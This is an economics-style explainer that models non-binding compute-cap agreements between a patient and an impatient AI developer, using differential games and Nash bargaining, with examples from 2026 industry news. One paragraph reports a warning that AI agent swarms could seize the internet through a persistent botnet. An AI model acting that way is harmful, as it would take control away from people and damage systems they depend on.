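# Stability of cooperative agreements among AI developers with different time preferences

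## Agreements between a patient and an impatient developer

Competing AI developers may still agree to hold back together, for instance by capping the computing power (compute) they use for their most advanced models, or by jointly funding safety research. Such an agreement is worth signing if it leaves each party better off than it would be alone, and it is stable if the parties keep it without a court or government forcing them to. Whether they do depends partly on how each weighs the future, because restraint reduces revenue and slows products immediately, while the benefit of a lower risk of serious harm is spread over many years. A developer that plans for the coming decades and one that needs results within two or three years may therefore disagree about whether the same cap is worthwhile.

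The problem became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement on competition. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement's main concern is that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet. Lawyers already use the term "pacing agreements", which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* defines as coordinated commitments among frontier laboratories to slow capability development until safety research catches up. The law firm also warns that US antitrust law may treat such a commitment as a pact between competitors to restrict output, so asking a court to enforce one would be risky. Government backing does not solve the enforcement problem either. Six companies that signed an AI accord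 with the Trump administration set dates in December for its first controls, but a committee of each company's own board will review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Suppose two developers can agree to cap their compute or fund safety work together, but nobody can enforce the agreement. One discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 25%, perhaps because the second has a higher cost of capital or a real chance of going out of business. Very little published work covers AI developers with different discount rates. Most of the relevant results come from economists' work on the same problem in other settings, mainly among countries that pollute a common atmosphere and firms that draw on a common resource.

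### Discounting and a shared stock

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a party marks down future gains and losses. Suppose a safety programme will spare each developer a loss of $100 million ten years from now. At 5% a year, compounded continuously, the patient developer would pay about $61 million today to avoid that loss. The impatient developer, at 25%, would pay about $8 million. If the loss were only a year away, the figures would be $95 million and $78 million, a gap negotiators could probably accept, so the two developers disagree mostly about distant losses.

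The distant future matters a lot here because risk accumulates. It is a shared stock, a quantity that every party adds to and has to live with, like carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose two developers together add 2 units of risk a year, and 5% of the existing risk fades each year as people find and fix flaws in older systems. The stock then climbs towards 40 units, where fading offsets the additions. If both developers stopped adding risk at that point, half of the stock would take nearly 14 years to fade.

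*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI competition around a shared quantity of this kind, the distance by which the more capable of two firms exceeds a safety threshold. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while the threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed. When the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face the same chance of a disaster that would end profits for both. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up. But the two firms share a single discount rate, so the model does not have a patient and an impatient side.

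### The running example

A small model with two different rates can carry most of the argument. Developer i uses an amount of compute Eᵢ and earns log Eᵢ a year from it. The stock of unmanaged risk, S, grows by the compute that both developers use and decays at the rate δ = 0.05:

dS/dt = E₁ + E₂ − 0.05 S

Each developer bears a harm of S a year, whoever caused it. Counting from today, developer i wants to make the following sum as large as possible:

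Jᵢ = ∫ e^(−ρᵢt) [log Eᵢ(t) − S(t)] dt, over all future dates t

with ρ₁ = 0.05 for the patient developer and ρ₂ = 0.25 for the impatient one. (A model of this type, in which the players' choices move a common stock in continuous time, is a differential game.)

The equations come from a pollution game in *Dynamic bargaining and time-consistency in linear-state and homogeneous linear-quadratic cooperative differential games* (Marín-Solano, 2021). The players are countries, Eᵢ is a country's emissions, S is the stock of pollution and δ is the rate at which nature absorbs it. The countries can also differ in how much they earn from emitting, how dirty their emissions are and how badly pollution hurts them. The example here sets all of those parameters to one, so the two sides differ only in patience. *Agreeability and Time Consistency in Linear-State Differential Games* (Jørgensen, Martín-Herrán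 and Zaccour, 2003) covers earlier work on games of this class in which all players share one discount rate. *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (Wu, Tur and Ye, 2025) includes two farsighted players and one who is entirely myopic. The example reinterprets emissions as compute and pollution as unmanaged risk. Its discount rates, 0.05 and 0.25, are assumptions chosen to make the contrast plain, not estimates of any company's rate.

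The reinterpretation's main strength is that it treats the harm as shared and delayed. The developer that uses an extra unit of compute collects all of the revenue this year, while both developers bear the harm, about 61% of which (before discounting) falls more than ten years later. The patient developer cares a good deal about this later harm, and the impatient one hardly at all. The logarithm is also sensible, because every doubling of compute adds the same amount, about 0.69 a year, so the first units are worth more than the last. But the payoff falls without limit as compute approaches zero, so neither developer would ever accept a complete halt. The model can therefore describe caps, but it is not useful for studying moratoria.

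Other simplifications are harder to defend. Harm rises linearly with the stock, so there is no threshold beyond which it suddenly gets much worse and no catastrophe that ends the game. Safety spending has no separate variable, so a developer that moves resources from training to safety just has a lower Eᵢ. The model also assumes that each developer can see exactly what the other is doing.

The running example's most serious omission is any gain from being first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, which is how most people picture the AI industry. In the running example, the patient developer's revenue does not depend on the impatient developer's compute, and the two affect each other only through risk. This probably makes cooperation look easier than it is. It also isolates the effect of interest, because a race for the lead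 cannot be the reason a deal breaks down in the example.

### Rules, schedules and what happens without a deal

The value of an agreement depends on what the developers would do without it, which in turn depends on the kind of plan they make. A fixed schedule sets an amount of compute for each future date, say 10 units this year and 9 the next. A feedback rule sets an amount for each level of risk, say 10 units while S is below 30 and 6 units once it is above. If an accident in the third year pushes S from 25 to 45, a developer following the rule cuts its compute from 10 units to 6, while one following the schedule keeps to its planned amounts.

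Two feedback rules form a feedback equilibrium (also called a "Markov perfect equilibrium") when each is the best reply to the other from every level of the stock, including levels that neither developer expected to see. This last condition rules out bluffs. For example, a developer's threat to triple its compute if its rival exceeds some limit cannot be part of a feedback equilibrium if carrying it out would hurt the developer itself. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in AI development that they call pacing. In it, a firm that has fallen behind always races, while the leader races up to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival has caught up.

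Schedules and rules generally lead to different outcomes, but they need not in the running example. One more unit of risk does the same damage whether S is 5 or 50, so a developer has no reason to change its compute when S changes, and its best rule is a constant. Marín-Solano notes that in games of this class, called linear-state games, an equilibrium in fixed schedules is also a feedback equilibrium. Equilibria in which players respond to the stock can also exist, but he works with the constant ones.

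### The threat point and the Nash product

The threat point is the payoff each party receives if bargaining fails. In a dynamic game, the feedback equilibrium payoffs are a natural choice, since the parties would play that equilibrium without an agreement.

In an example with invented payoffs, the patient developer would get 10 without a deal and the impatient developer would get 4. They are considering three possible caps.

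| Cap | Patient developer gets | Impatient developer gets | Gains over the threat point | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 11 | 7 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 12.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Tight | 15 | 4.5 | 5 and 0.5 | 2.5 |

All three caps beat having no deal. The Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash, selects the agreement with the largest product of gains:

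(J₁ − W₁) × (J₂ − W₂)

where Wᵢ is what developer i gets at the threat point. In the table that is the middle cap. The tight cap has the larger total, 19.5 against 18, but nearly all of its benefit goes to the patient side, and a product comes out small whenever one of its factors does.

If the impatient developer finds a way to earn 5 on its own, it will refuse the tight cap. The product for the middle cap falls to 1.25 and the product for the loose cap to 2, so the developers agree on the loose cap. The impatient developer gets better terms only because it now has less to lose from walking away.

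One reason to multiply the two developers' gains rather than add them is that their payoffs are on different scales. A steady $1 million a year forever is worth $20 million today at a 5% discount rate but only $4 million at 25%, so a plain sum of present values favours the patient developer. Doubling or halving one developer's units changes every product in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which agreement is chosen. The formula can also allow for one developer being the stronger negotiator. Marín-Solano uses a version that raises each gain to a power, and equal powers give Nash's original formula.

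### Staying in the deal

Early work on cooperation over time assumed that agreements were binding, so it did not address what happens after signing. The tutorial *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007) rejects that assumption because rational players have no reason to keep a promise once they can do better by breaking it, and because in practice many business partners and spouses end up in court.

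If the deal is not binding, the parties can reopen it. Suppose two developers sign a ten-year cap, and in the fourth year the impatient one asks for a looser one. How much it can extract depends on what both expect to happen if the new talks fail. Failure would do both a great deal of harm if it ended their cooperation permanently, but almost none if they returned to negotiations a week later. Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí (2020) analyzed bargaining between players with different discount rates on the assumption that a breakdown is permanent. *A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting* (2021), by the same economists, assumes instead that the players can negotiate again immediately. The choice of assumption affects which deals survive.

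To define "survive" precisely, let Vᵢ be the payoff developer i can expect from now on if the deal continues, and Wᵢ the payoff it can expect if cooperation ends now. Both are evaluated at the current date and level of risk.

- An agreement is **time-consistent** if Vᵢ is at least as large as Wᵢ for every party, at every date along the path that the agreement itself produces.
- An agreement is **agreeable** if the same is true from every level of risk that the game could reach, including levels that only a breach or an accident would bring about.

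Suppose a deal is meant to hold S at around 20, with a clause under which both developers must cut sharply if S rises much above that. As long as S stays near 20, both developers gain and the deal is time-consistent. Then one developer ignores its cap for a while and S reaches 45. The clause now requires cuts so deep that the impatient developer would rather have no deal. This means the deal was never agreeable, although the problem would not have come to light if S had stayed at 20.

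Both tests compare keeping the deal with losing it altogether. A deal can therefore pass both even if a developer could do better still by secretly exceeding its own cap while the other keeps to its side. Preventing that kind of cheating needs a separate remedy.

The literature does not use these terms consistently. The definitions above are Marín-Solano's. Hoof (2020), in *On a class of linear-state differential games*, calls a deal "time-consistent" if the parties would choose it again when they renegotiated later, and "subgame individually rational" if it stays worthwhile to each party. A deal can be the second without being the first. For example, two developers might both want to replace a cap with a better one while both still prefer the old cap to having none.

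### Gains at signing and gains later

The question about any such agreement, then, is whether each developer gains at signing and still gains at every later date. The working paper *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2001) addresses much the same question of whether a bargain that is individually rational at the start remains so as the state of the game changes.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI agreement that is worth keeping at signing but not later. A leading and a following country agree to a 36-month pause, and each pays for monitoring to deter the other from advancing in secret. In Gan's illustrative numbers, racing is worth 1.0 to each country. The pause, after the cost of monitoring, is worth 1.64 at the start, 1.04 at month 18 and 0.70 at month 24, when both countries would refuse to pay for it. The last workable date is month 18.9. The visible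 gap between the two countries stays the same throughout, but each side's stock of chips keeps growing, so a secret programme could catch up faster, and deterring it eventually takes more monitoring than the pause is worth. Unequal patience plays no part in this result, and the dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs rather than estimating them.

In the running example, the level of risk cannot cause anything of that sort. The risk already in the stock fades at its own pace whatever the developers do next, so it lowers each developer's payoff by the same amount with or without a deal and drops out of the comparison between Vᵢ and Wᵢ. This is why Marín-Solano finds that, for the constant policies he studies in linear-state games, a time-consistent agreement is also agreeable. Hoof also proves that, in a class of these games, if the parties may choose only constant strategies, any deal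 they have reason to sign is one they will continue to have reason to keep.

This favors a flat cap up to a point, but two developers with different discount rates can usually both do better, as judged at signing, with a plan that changes over time. De-Paz, Marín-Solano and Navas (2011) show that when discount rates differ, the parties will later want to revise the jointly optimal plan.

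## Why developers may discount the future differently

The leaders of the impatient developer may doubt that their company will survive long enough to profit from the next decade. This doubt has the same effect on their decisions as impatience, even if they care about that decade as much as anyone does.

### The effective discount rate

Let ρ be a developer's pure time preference, and suppose that in any short stretch of time dt there is a chance h dt that it drops out. It might go bankrupt or be taken over, its leaders might lose their jobs, or a rival might overtake it for good. If h stays constant, the chance of lasting until date t is the product of many small chances of survival. Splitting the period into n steps gives (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ht) as the steps get shorter. A payoff at date t then has the weight

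e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ+h)t)

The effective discount rate is the sum ρ + h. A pure rate of 5% and a hazard of 20% a year add up to the example's 25%, so the two developers could have identical preferences and differ only in their hazard rates. At that hazard, a developer has about an 18% chance of dropping out within a year and a 14% chance of lasting ten years.

The formula assumes that nothing matters to the developer after it drops out. This is reasonable for revenue but much less reasonable for harm, because an accident can still hurt an executive who has lost their job. In the running example, the discounted harm to a developer from one more unit of risk, added up over all future time, is 10 at a rate of 5% and 3.3 at a rate of 25%. People who expect to suffer from an accident whether or not their company survives should use the lower rate for harm, even if they use the higher one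 for revenue. Using 25% for both therefore fits a developer whose decision-makers consider only the company's finances.

Fudenberg and Koh use the same kind of weight, with the chance of a shared disaster in place of h. They find that a lower discount rate makes pacing an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions and racing an equilibrium under a narrower range. But because the disaster is shared, its probability adds the same amount to both firms' effective discount rates and cannot explain why one firm is less patient than the other.

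How much the difference matters depends on the delay:

| Years until the payoff | Weight at 5% | Weight at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The impatient developer discounts a payoff two years away as heavily as the patient one discounts a payoff ten years away. If a pause delays all of a developer's profits by two years without reducing them, the present value of those profits falls by about 10% for the patient developer and 39% for the impatient one.

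### What waiting costs

The best-known recent request for a delay was for about that long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well (quoted in Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

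Anthropic can probably afford this better than OpenAI, its main rival, can. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on about $17 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. If anything, these figures understate the gap, because OpenAI's loss is adjusted and Anthropic's is not. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin was 11%, according to a Bloomberg figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his commentary on the company's prospectus.

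The two companies' reserves matter as well. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). That would cover about three months of losses at the third-quarter rate, though OpenAI can also draw on any money it already had. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion before its initial public offering (IPO). The IPO raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

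Anthropic has also committed to spending $45 billion to $66 billion a year with hardware and cloud suppliers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The company's roughly $210 billion would cover those commitments for three to nearly five years if it had no revenue and paid no staff. The money could run out sooner, since estimates of the total commitments range from $475 billion over a decade in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) to Mowshowitz's roughly $800 billion.

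*Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that one of these contracts, for computing capacity from SpaceXAI, costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it slows down, so the bill is not strictly a cost of waiting, but it makes a fall in revenue more dangerous and so raises h.

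Investors who fund a loss of $10.9 billion a quarter are waiting for profits that may be years away, so the losses don't mean that OpenAI's backers are impatient. The losses matter because OpenAI needs another round of funding and can't be sure of getting it.

A stock-market listing can raise or lower a developer's effective discount rate. It brings in cash, which lowers the risk of bankruptcy, but in the months before it the developer has more reason to avoid disappointing investors. In October, some of Anthropic's current and prospective investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI may have this period ahead of it. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would be ready to list in 2027 but gave no date,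 according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026). If the pressure from investors eases after a listing, a constant hazard rate is a poor way to model it, and a developer that refuses a pause one year might accept the same pause the next.

### Who can lose control

Founders have one less reason to hurry if nobody can dismiss them. According to IBTimes UK, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Public shareholders therefore cannot remove the leadership for moving too slowly. The founders still have reason to care about the share price, because each holds between 230 million and 246 million ordinary shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion at the offer price. Mowshowitz notes that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left, and he doubts that it is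 really a safety body. A nonprofit parent could protect managers from investors in a similar way, but it would not help with a shortage of cash.

Governments can add to the hazard. US officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model while the company was preparing to go public, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. A developer that fears losing a product this way has reason to earn what it can from the product now.

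Governments that sign agreements also risk losing office. A government with an even chance of losing office every four years faces an average hazard of about 17% a year, close to the impatient developer's 20%. But nearly all of that risk falls on election day. Just after a victory, a government can count on several years in office, so it may accept a burdensome agreement more easily than in the year before a vote. A president in a final term knows when he will leave, and how much he cares about what happens afterwards depends on his concern for his party, his reputation or the public.

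### Beliefs about when powerful AI arrives

A developer might expect very powerful AI in about two years and believe that whoever builds it first will win the market permanently. If the arrival date is uncertain and every rival is equally likely to be first, most of the yearly risk to the developer's future profits comes from the arrival of that AI. The developer would then see each year of waiting as extremely damaging.

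Under the same forecast, the danger is also closer. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents only somewhat more capable than those of summer 2026 could seize the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) within 6 to 12 months, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The patient developer gives a harm one year away a weight of 0.95 and the impatient developer gives it 0.78, so even the impatient developer would take it seriously if it believed the forecast. Short timelines can therefore be a reason to hurry or to stop. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do.

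### What leaders say about waiting

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's actions are harder to interpret. The Straits Times reported that the company released its Opus 5.5 model after Amodei's September essay to try to keep up with OpenAI. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

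Amodei has also claimed that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it has sometimes done so and sometimes has not.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta waited at least once without any agreement, so we shouldn't conclude that Amodei is patient and Zuckerberg is not.

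Critics have offered other explanations for Amodei's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Alberto, who prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value, reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of the IPO. Patience also strengthens a developer's bargaining position, so every developer has a motive to exaggerate how patient it is.

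### Telling impatience from other motives

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of any AI developer's discount rate, and it would be difficult to infer one from haste alone, since doubt about future losses can lead to the same behavior as impatience. The impatient developer would pay at most about $8 million now to avoid a certain loss of $100 million in ten years. A patient developer would pay the same amount if it saw only a 13.5% chance of the loss.

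The impatient developer and the patient doubter behave differently when the date of the possible loss changes. If the loss is one year away, the impatient developer will pay $78 million to avoid it, while the patient doubter will pay only $13 million. An impatient developer would therefore spend freely on preventing near-term accidents but very little on distant ones, even when it privately rates both as equally likely and equally bad. Without those private estimates, low spending on distant risks might only mean that the developer thinks those risks are small.

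A large private prize could also explain why developers rush. The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with four parameters: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In some cases both sides race, even though none of these parameters is a discount rate. Donald Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins" fits a belief in an enormous prize at least as well as it fits impatience. A patient developer may even want such a prize more, because it cares about the later decades of profit. One way to detect this motive would be to offer a pause that preserves everyone's current position. A leader racing to protect its lead should like the offer, but a follower hoping to overtake should not.

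A developer that distrusts its rivals would refuse to stop alone but would be willing to stop if everyone else verifiably did. Anthropic's position, as Mowshowitz reads it, fits this pattern, though it also fits a leader that wants to keep its lead. An impatient developer, by contrast, would object to a long joint pause even if it could monitor its rivals constantly.

Financial markets provide limited evidence of how developers discount the future. A simple formula values a company at its yearly profit divided by (r − g), where r is the investors' discount rate and g is the growth they expect. A price of 20 times profit is consistent with r = 10% and g = 5%, but also with r = 25% and g = 20%. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, and Moran reports that its revenue was $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Its new shareholders are clearly counting on distant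 profits, but the price doesn't show whether they are patient or just optimistic. Long compute contracts are no better as evidence, because an impatient company gives little weight today to a payment due in 2036.

Bond yields are more useful for estimating the part of h that comes from the risk of bankruptcy. A lender who would recover nothing in a bankruptcy has to charge extra interest roughly equal to that part of h to break even. The extra interest is only a rough guide, because real lenders usually recover something and also charge for bearing risk. It also leaves out the chance that the developer is overtaken.

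A sudden change in funding would be a better test of whether financial pressure makes developers impatient. Anthropic's listing gave it $79 billion without changing how dangerous AI is. If the company was hurrying because it feared running out of money, it should now be more willing to wait, and Amodei says that its stronger finances have strengthened its resolve. But one company's word is weak evidence, and the listing also put Anthropic under pressure to maintain its share price.

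### How an agreement changes the hazard

An agreement can change a developer's hazard h, which has been fixed so far. If the impatient developer mainly fears being overtaken, a cap that binds every serious rival might cut its hazard from 20% to 10%. Its effective rate would then fall to 15%, and the weight it gives to a payoff ten years away would rise from 0.08 to 0.22. A cap that leaves out an important rival could raise the hazard instead.

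If the main danger is bankruptcy, the cap's effect depends on whether it reduces costs faster than revenue. A developer that can cancel its chip orders may become less likely to go bankrupt, but if a developer has to pay for capacity it is no longer allowed to use, its hazard may rise to 30%, which would lower the ten-year weight to 0.03.

An agreement that lowers h also changes the comparison between Vᵢ, the value of continuing with the deal, and Wᵢ, the value of ending it. The developer would discount Vᵢ at 15% and Wᵢ at 25%, so it would become less patient as soon as it expected the deal to collapse. The running example misses this effect because it uses 25% for both.

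## What each developer does without an agreement

If talks fail, each developer in the running example picks the amount of compute that suits it best, counting only the harm to itself. These choices determine the threat point.

### Solving the running example

Suppose developer j uses a constant amount Eⱼ. Let Wᵢ(S) be the most that developer i can then get from now on if the current level of risk is S. Economists find it with the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, in which developer i chooses Eᵢ to make the right side as large as possible:

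ρᵢWᵢ(S) = max { log Eᵢ − S + Wᵢ′(S) × (Eᵢ + Eⱼ − 0.05 S) }

The left side is a year's interest on the value of the game. The right side is this year's payoff plus the change in that value as risk rises or falls. The slope Wᵢ′(S) is how much one more unit of risk changes the value.

Harm is proportional to S, so a sensible guess is the straight line Wᵢ(S) = aᵢS + bᵢ. Another unit of compute adds 1/Eᵢ to revenue and changes future value by aᵢ, which is negative, whatever the value of S. At the developer's best choice the two cancel, so Eᵢ = −1/aᵢ.

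To find aᵢ, compare the terms that contain S on each side of the equation. They match if ρᵢaᵢ = −1 − 0.05aᵢ, which gives

aᵢ = −1/(ρᵢ + 0.05) and therefore Eᵢ = ρᵢ + 0.05

A unit of risk therefore lowers the patient developer's payoff by 10 and the impatient developer's by 3.3, as before. The patient developer uses 0.10 units of compute a year and the impatient one uses 0.30, for a total of 0.40. The stock of risk moves towards 0.40/0.05 = 8, and three-quarters of it comes from the impatient developer.

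The remaining terms of the equation give the constant:

bᵢ = (1/ρᵢ) × [log Eᵢ − (E₁ + E₂)/(ρᵢ + 0.05)]

It is about −126.1 for the patient developer and −10.1 for the impatient one. Both values are negative partly because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so their signs aren't meaningful on their own. The threat point is then W₁ = −126.1 − 10S and W₂ = −10.1 − 3.3S.

Neither developer's choice depends on what the other does. The impatient developer would use 0.30 even if the patient one used none, because its rival's compute adds to the total harm without changing the harm from one more unit of its own.

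Marín-Solano derives the general formula for his pollution game, Eᵢ = γᵢ(ρᵢ + δ)/(φᵢβᵢ), where γᵢ measures how much a country earns from emitting, φᵢ how badly pollution hurts it, and βᵢ how dirty its emissions are. If the patient developer earned three times as much from compute, it too would use 0.30, so heavy use of compute is poor evidence of impatience.

### Who loses more if talks fail

The two developers discount differently, so their gains and losses are easier to compare when each is converted into a steady yearly amount with the same present value. By this measure, the impatient developer's compute causes the patient one a loss of 3.0 a year, while the patient developer's compute causes the impatient one a loss of only 0.33. Even if the patient developer gave up compute altogether, the impatient one would gain no more than it would from 40% extra compute that carried no risk.

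Suppose the developers negotiate over an equal percentage cut, starting from 0.10 and 0.30. Their yearly gains over no deal would be as follows.

| Cut by both developers | Patient developer's gain | Impatient developer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 31% | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1.31 | −0.03 |
| 75% | 1.61 | −0.39 |

The patient developer would most like a cut of 75%, and the impatient developer a cut of 25%. The impatient developer would prefer no deal to a cut above about 45%. Among equal percentage cuts, the Nash product is largest at about 31%, much closer to the impatient developer's preferred cut.

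In the figures above, patience weakens a developer's bargaining position because the patient developer has far more to lose from a world without limits, and its rival knows this. Patience normally helps a negotiator hold out for better terms, but the Nash solution leaves out the time spent haggling, so the figures don't include this advantage. A developer may therefore have a reason to exaggerate its impatience, at least when the talks are short.

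### Threats that a developer would carry out

The impatient developer could try to get an even better deal by threatening to use 0.60 units if talks fail. The patient developer would then lose another 3.0 a year. But the impatient developer would also lose 0.31 a year compared with using 0.30, and once talks had failed it would have nothing left to gain from the extra compute, so the patient developer should expect it to go back to 0.30.

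A feedback equilibrium rules out bluffs of this kind, so it makes a better threat point. Marín-Solano treats playing it permanently as a credible threat, provided that the parties cannot reopen talks later. (If a breakdown lasts only a moment, the developers in this model use the same amounts of compute during it, although they may strike a different bargain.)

John Nash proposed another approach in 1953, in which the parties first choose threats to influence the bargain that follows. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies bargaining between agents who cannot communicate, shows that chosen threats can lead to a bargain that is worse than a Nash equilibrium. This could happen in the running example if the patient developer believed the threat of 0.60. It would accept terms that left it almost 3.0 a year worse off than the ordinary equilibrium, because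 the threatened outcome would be even worse.

The impatient developer would have the advantage if each developer could choose its threat. If the patient developer carried out a threat to double its own compute to 0.20, it would lose 0.31 a year and its rival would lose 0.33. The impatient developer would also lose 0.31 a year by carrying out its threat, but it would do nine times as much damage to its rival.

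Nash's approach makes sense if the parties can bind themselves to their threats. An AI developer might try to do this by signing long chip contracts that it cannot cancel, since capacity it has already paid for is cheap to use. This would make its threat more believable, but the developer might still not carry it out, because it would suffer from the added risk.

The worst punishment available is an even less suitable threat point. In the running example, there is no worst punishment, because compute has no upper limit and neither does the harm that a developer could cause. If each developer could use at most 1 unit, the impatient one could make the patient one lose 7 a year by using the full unit, and would itself lose about 1.1. Such punishments may help deter cheating on a deal, but they are a poor guide to what would happen without one.

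### When the rival reacts to the level of risk

Economists call an equilibrium in fixed schedules an open-loop equilibrium. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2026) calls this kind of equilibrium weakly time-consistent and a feedback equilibrium strongly time-consistent. With weak time consistency, the players still want to follow their schedules if everything goes as expected, but they may not after an accident or a mistake.

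In the running example, a linear-state game, the constant amounts of 0.10 and 0.30 are an equilibrium of both kinds. The two kinds differ when harm rises with the square of the stock, which makes the game linear-quadratic (quadratic payoffs and a stock that moves linearly). An extra unit of risk then does more damage when S is high, so each developer has a reason to cut back as S rises and knows that its rival will do the same. If the impatient developer adds a unit of risk today, it can expect the patient one to offset part of it over the following years, which makes adding risk more attractive. Both developers reason this way, so the total ends up higher.

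Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, give a formula for this effect in a climate game with N identical players. A player weights the harm that an extra unit of pollution does t years from now by

exp( −(ρ + δ)t + (N − 1) ∫ φ′(x(s)) ds ), with the integral running from 0 to t

Here x is the stock of pollution and φ′ is the change in each rival's emissions when the stock rises by one unit. A negative φ′ works like additional impatience. Suppose a rival cuts its compute by 0.05 a year for every extra unit of risk, and each unit does a constant harm of 1 a year. The discounted harm from a unit then falls from 10 to 6.7 for the patient developer and from 3.3 to 2.9 for the impatient one. The patient developer's restraint weakens more because it gives more weight to harm in later years, some of which its rival will now remove.

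### The fishery game

*The Great Fish War* (1980), by economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman, is the classic model of a rival that reacts to the stock. Two countries fish the same waters. At the start of a year there are x fish, the countries catch c₁ and c₂, and the rest grow to (x − c₁ − c₂)^α by the next year, with α between 0 and 1. Country i gets a payoff of log cᵢ from its catch and weights a payoff one year ahead by the discount factor δᵢ.

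The solution again starts with a guess, this time that a country's value is Aᵢ log x plus a constant. If next year's stock is proportional to x^α, the terms in log x match when Aᵢ = 1 + αδᵢAᵢ, so Aᵢ = 1/(1 − αδᵢ). Each country then raises its catch until one more fish today is worth as much as one more fish left in the water. Solving the two conditions together gives

c₁ = αδ₂(1 − αδ₁)x / [1 − (1 − αδ₁)(1 − αδ₂)]

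and the same expression with the subscripts exchanged for c₂. If the discount factors are equal, each country catches (1 − αδ₁)/(2 − αδ₁) of the stock.

This example uses α = 0.5 and discount factors of 0.95 for a patient country and 0.78 for an impatient one, which correspond to yearly discount rates of about 5% and 25%. Two patient countries would each catch 34% of the fish and leave 31%. If one of them is impatient, it catches 43%, the patient country catches 30%, and 27% remain. In the long run, the patient country's yearly catch is 23% smaller than it would be with an equally patient rival, because the stock is smaller and the country takes a smaller share of it. In the running example, by contrast, the patient developer uses 0.10 whoever its rival is.

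The fishery also shows that fixed schedules can be misleading. If two patient countries each commit to a schedule of catches, they leave 47.5% of the fish, exactly what a single patient owner would leave. Each country can keep all the growth from any fish it spares, because its rival's future catches do not change. With feedback rules they leave 31%, because the rival takes a share of any fish that a country spares. Using the open-loop outcome as the threat point would therefore wrongly imply that the two countries had nothing to gain from an agreement.

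### More than one possible breakdown

A game can have several feedback equilibria, so the threat point need not be the single pair of payoffs used so far. Marín-Solano cites a 2017 result by the economist Larry Karp for a linear-state game with identical players. As the game's last date moves further away, the players' behavior approaches one equilibrium, in which nobody reacts to the stock. This matches the constant amounts in the running example. If the game has no last date, there are also many equilibria in which players do react.

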